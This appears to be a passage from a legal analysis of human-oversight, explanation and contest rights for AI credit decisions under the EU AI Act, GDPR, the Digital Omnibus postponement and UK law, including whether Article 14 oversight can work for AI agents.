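Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the gap is larger. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, but the paper argues that this duty doesn't clearly require them to set up complex oversight arrangements that the provider has specified. This may be too pessimistic, because the instructions have to describe the oversight measures, and a court could find that a bank that ignored those measures had not followed the instructions.

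Before using a high-risk credit model, a bank must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The bank has to set out who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, and what it will do if that harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty doesn't cover many other uses with similar risks, such as managing employees.

If a deployer makes a significant decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit models, Article 86 lets the person affected ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies even if an officer reviewed the case properly. But it doesn't entitle the person to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

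### When these duties begin

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

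*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm COBALT, explains that the delay occurred because the technical standards, the procedures for checking compliance and the European Commission's guidelines were not ready. The Commission has since issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Those guidelines do not cover what effective oversight should look like in practice.

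The date for Article 86 is less clear. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Articles 13, 14 and 26 are in those sections, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, which suggests that its original date of 2 August 2026 still stands. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are also postponed. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use the article before December 2027.

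According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus also clarified the grace period for existing systems. Under Article 111, the duties apply to a high-risk system that was already in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A private bank that keeps its present model unchanged could therefore stay outside these rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

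### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

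UK law allows more automated decision-making than EU law. In the EU, a company may make significant decisions automatically only if an exception applies. In the UK, it generally needs only to provide safeguards, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had already rejected token review in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law. Under that guidance, reviewers must actively weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against that recommendation. These requirements are close to the conditions for an effective overseer, but they don't address incentives.

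The British test and the SCHUFA judgment could lead to different results. Suppose a bank officer reads every file carefully but agrees with an outside agency's low score 98% of the time. Her involvement looks meaningful under the British test. An applicant in the EU could still argue that the bank draws strongly on the score, because a low score nearly always leads to refusal. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

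### What the refused nurse can do

If the nurse lives in the EU and the bank refuses her loan in October 2026, her rights depend on how the bank made the decision.

| How the bank refused her | What she can learn | Whom she can ask to reconsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model refused her automatically | How the bank used her debt and job history to reach the result | A person at the bank, if it relies on contract or consent |
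| An officer signed without checking | The same, if the review was only nominal | The same |
| An officer checked the file properly | Her personal data, and possibly an explanation under Article 86 | Nobody, under the GDPR or the AI Act |

A separate EU directive on consumer credit comes too late for this refusal, but it could help the nurse in the last row if she applied again after 20 November 2026. From that date, national rules must let borrowers ask for an explanation and a human review even if automated processing was only part of the assessment. The directive doesn't cover mortgages.

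The nurse may find it hard to prove that an officer's review was nominal, because she can't see how long the officer spent on her file. She can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand that information from the bank. If the bank has kept only a log of the officer's confirmation, the authority may not be able to tell whether the review was nominal either. If the score came from an outside agency, the nurse may have to ask that agency for the explanation, even though she applied to the bank for the loan.

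She could use all these rights correctly and still not get the loan, because the right to contest a decision gets her a hearing but doesn't oblige the bank to agree with her. The person who reconsiders her case might look only at the debt and job history that the model used, since Article 22 doesn't specify what evidence they must consult. The bank normally has a month to answer a request under Article 15 and can take two more if the request is complex, by which time she may have lost the house she wanted to buy.

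### Whether Article 14 can work for AI agents

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and many AI agents are not high-risk. An agent that assesses loan applicants would be, but one that sorts a research leader's email probably wouldn't.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse its actions, and that this kind of control is difficult to establish over agents. Agents may act too fast for people to follow, and several may work together. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic shutdown, which is hard when an agent meets new situations. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions are irreversible.

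Missing information is another obstacle to oversight. A company that builds a lending agent on another company's language model has to help overseers understand the agent's limits. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act doesn't require the model's developer to disclose enough detail for the company to do this.

These are good reasons to doubt that an officer could supervise every step an agent takes, but Article 14 doesn't clearly require her to. It requires appropriate and proportionate oversight, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A bank could let an agent collect documents and calculate a risk without interruption, but hold every refusal until an officer has checked it. The officer would then control the step that matters most, and an agent stopped there would be in a safe state because the refusal letter would not have been sent.

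This solution works only if the provider can identify the harmful steps in advance. If the agent also contacts the nurse's employer to check her job history, it may reveal that she has applied for a loan, and stopping the agent would not undo the disclosure. The provider could forbid such contact or make the agent ask first. If the provider can't identify or prevent irreversible actions, the agent will be hard to reconcile with Article 14, and the bank should not use it for this task.

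### The duty to give reasons

Public authorities often have an older duty to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they used AI. The EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights impose this duty on EU institutions, and many countries impose similar duties on their own authorities. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law, describes the duty's purpose as enabling people to challenge decisions and courts to review them.

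The duty applies to the decision, so an authority can't avoid it by showing that an official was involved. If the duty covered a Polish job centre, a clerk who accepted the computer's category would have to justify assigning it to the person in front of her. A private bank generally has no equivalent duty in administrative law, so the nurse has to rely mainly on data protection law.

The law is less clear about what an official who relied on an AI system has to explain. She might say only that a fraud model gave someone a high score, or she might have to say why the score was high and why she accepted it. Only the fuller answer would give the person something to dispute. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* concludes that the duty to explain is a useful starting point but leaves several such questions open, and that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act it examined settled them. For high-risk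 systems, Article 86 of the final Act fills part of this gap by requiring the authority to explain the system's role in the decision.

Stated reasons can also differ from the real ones. An official could accept a score without thinking and then write a plausible justification, or have a language model write it. A court that sees only the justification may not notice the difference, which is another reason to keep records from the time of the decision.

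The duty to give reasons is stronger than a right to information alone, because a court can annul a decision if the reasons are inadequate. The court's power to annul, not the explanation, forces the authority to decide again.
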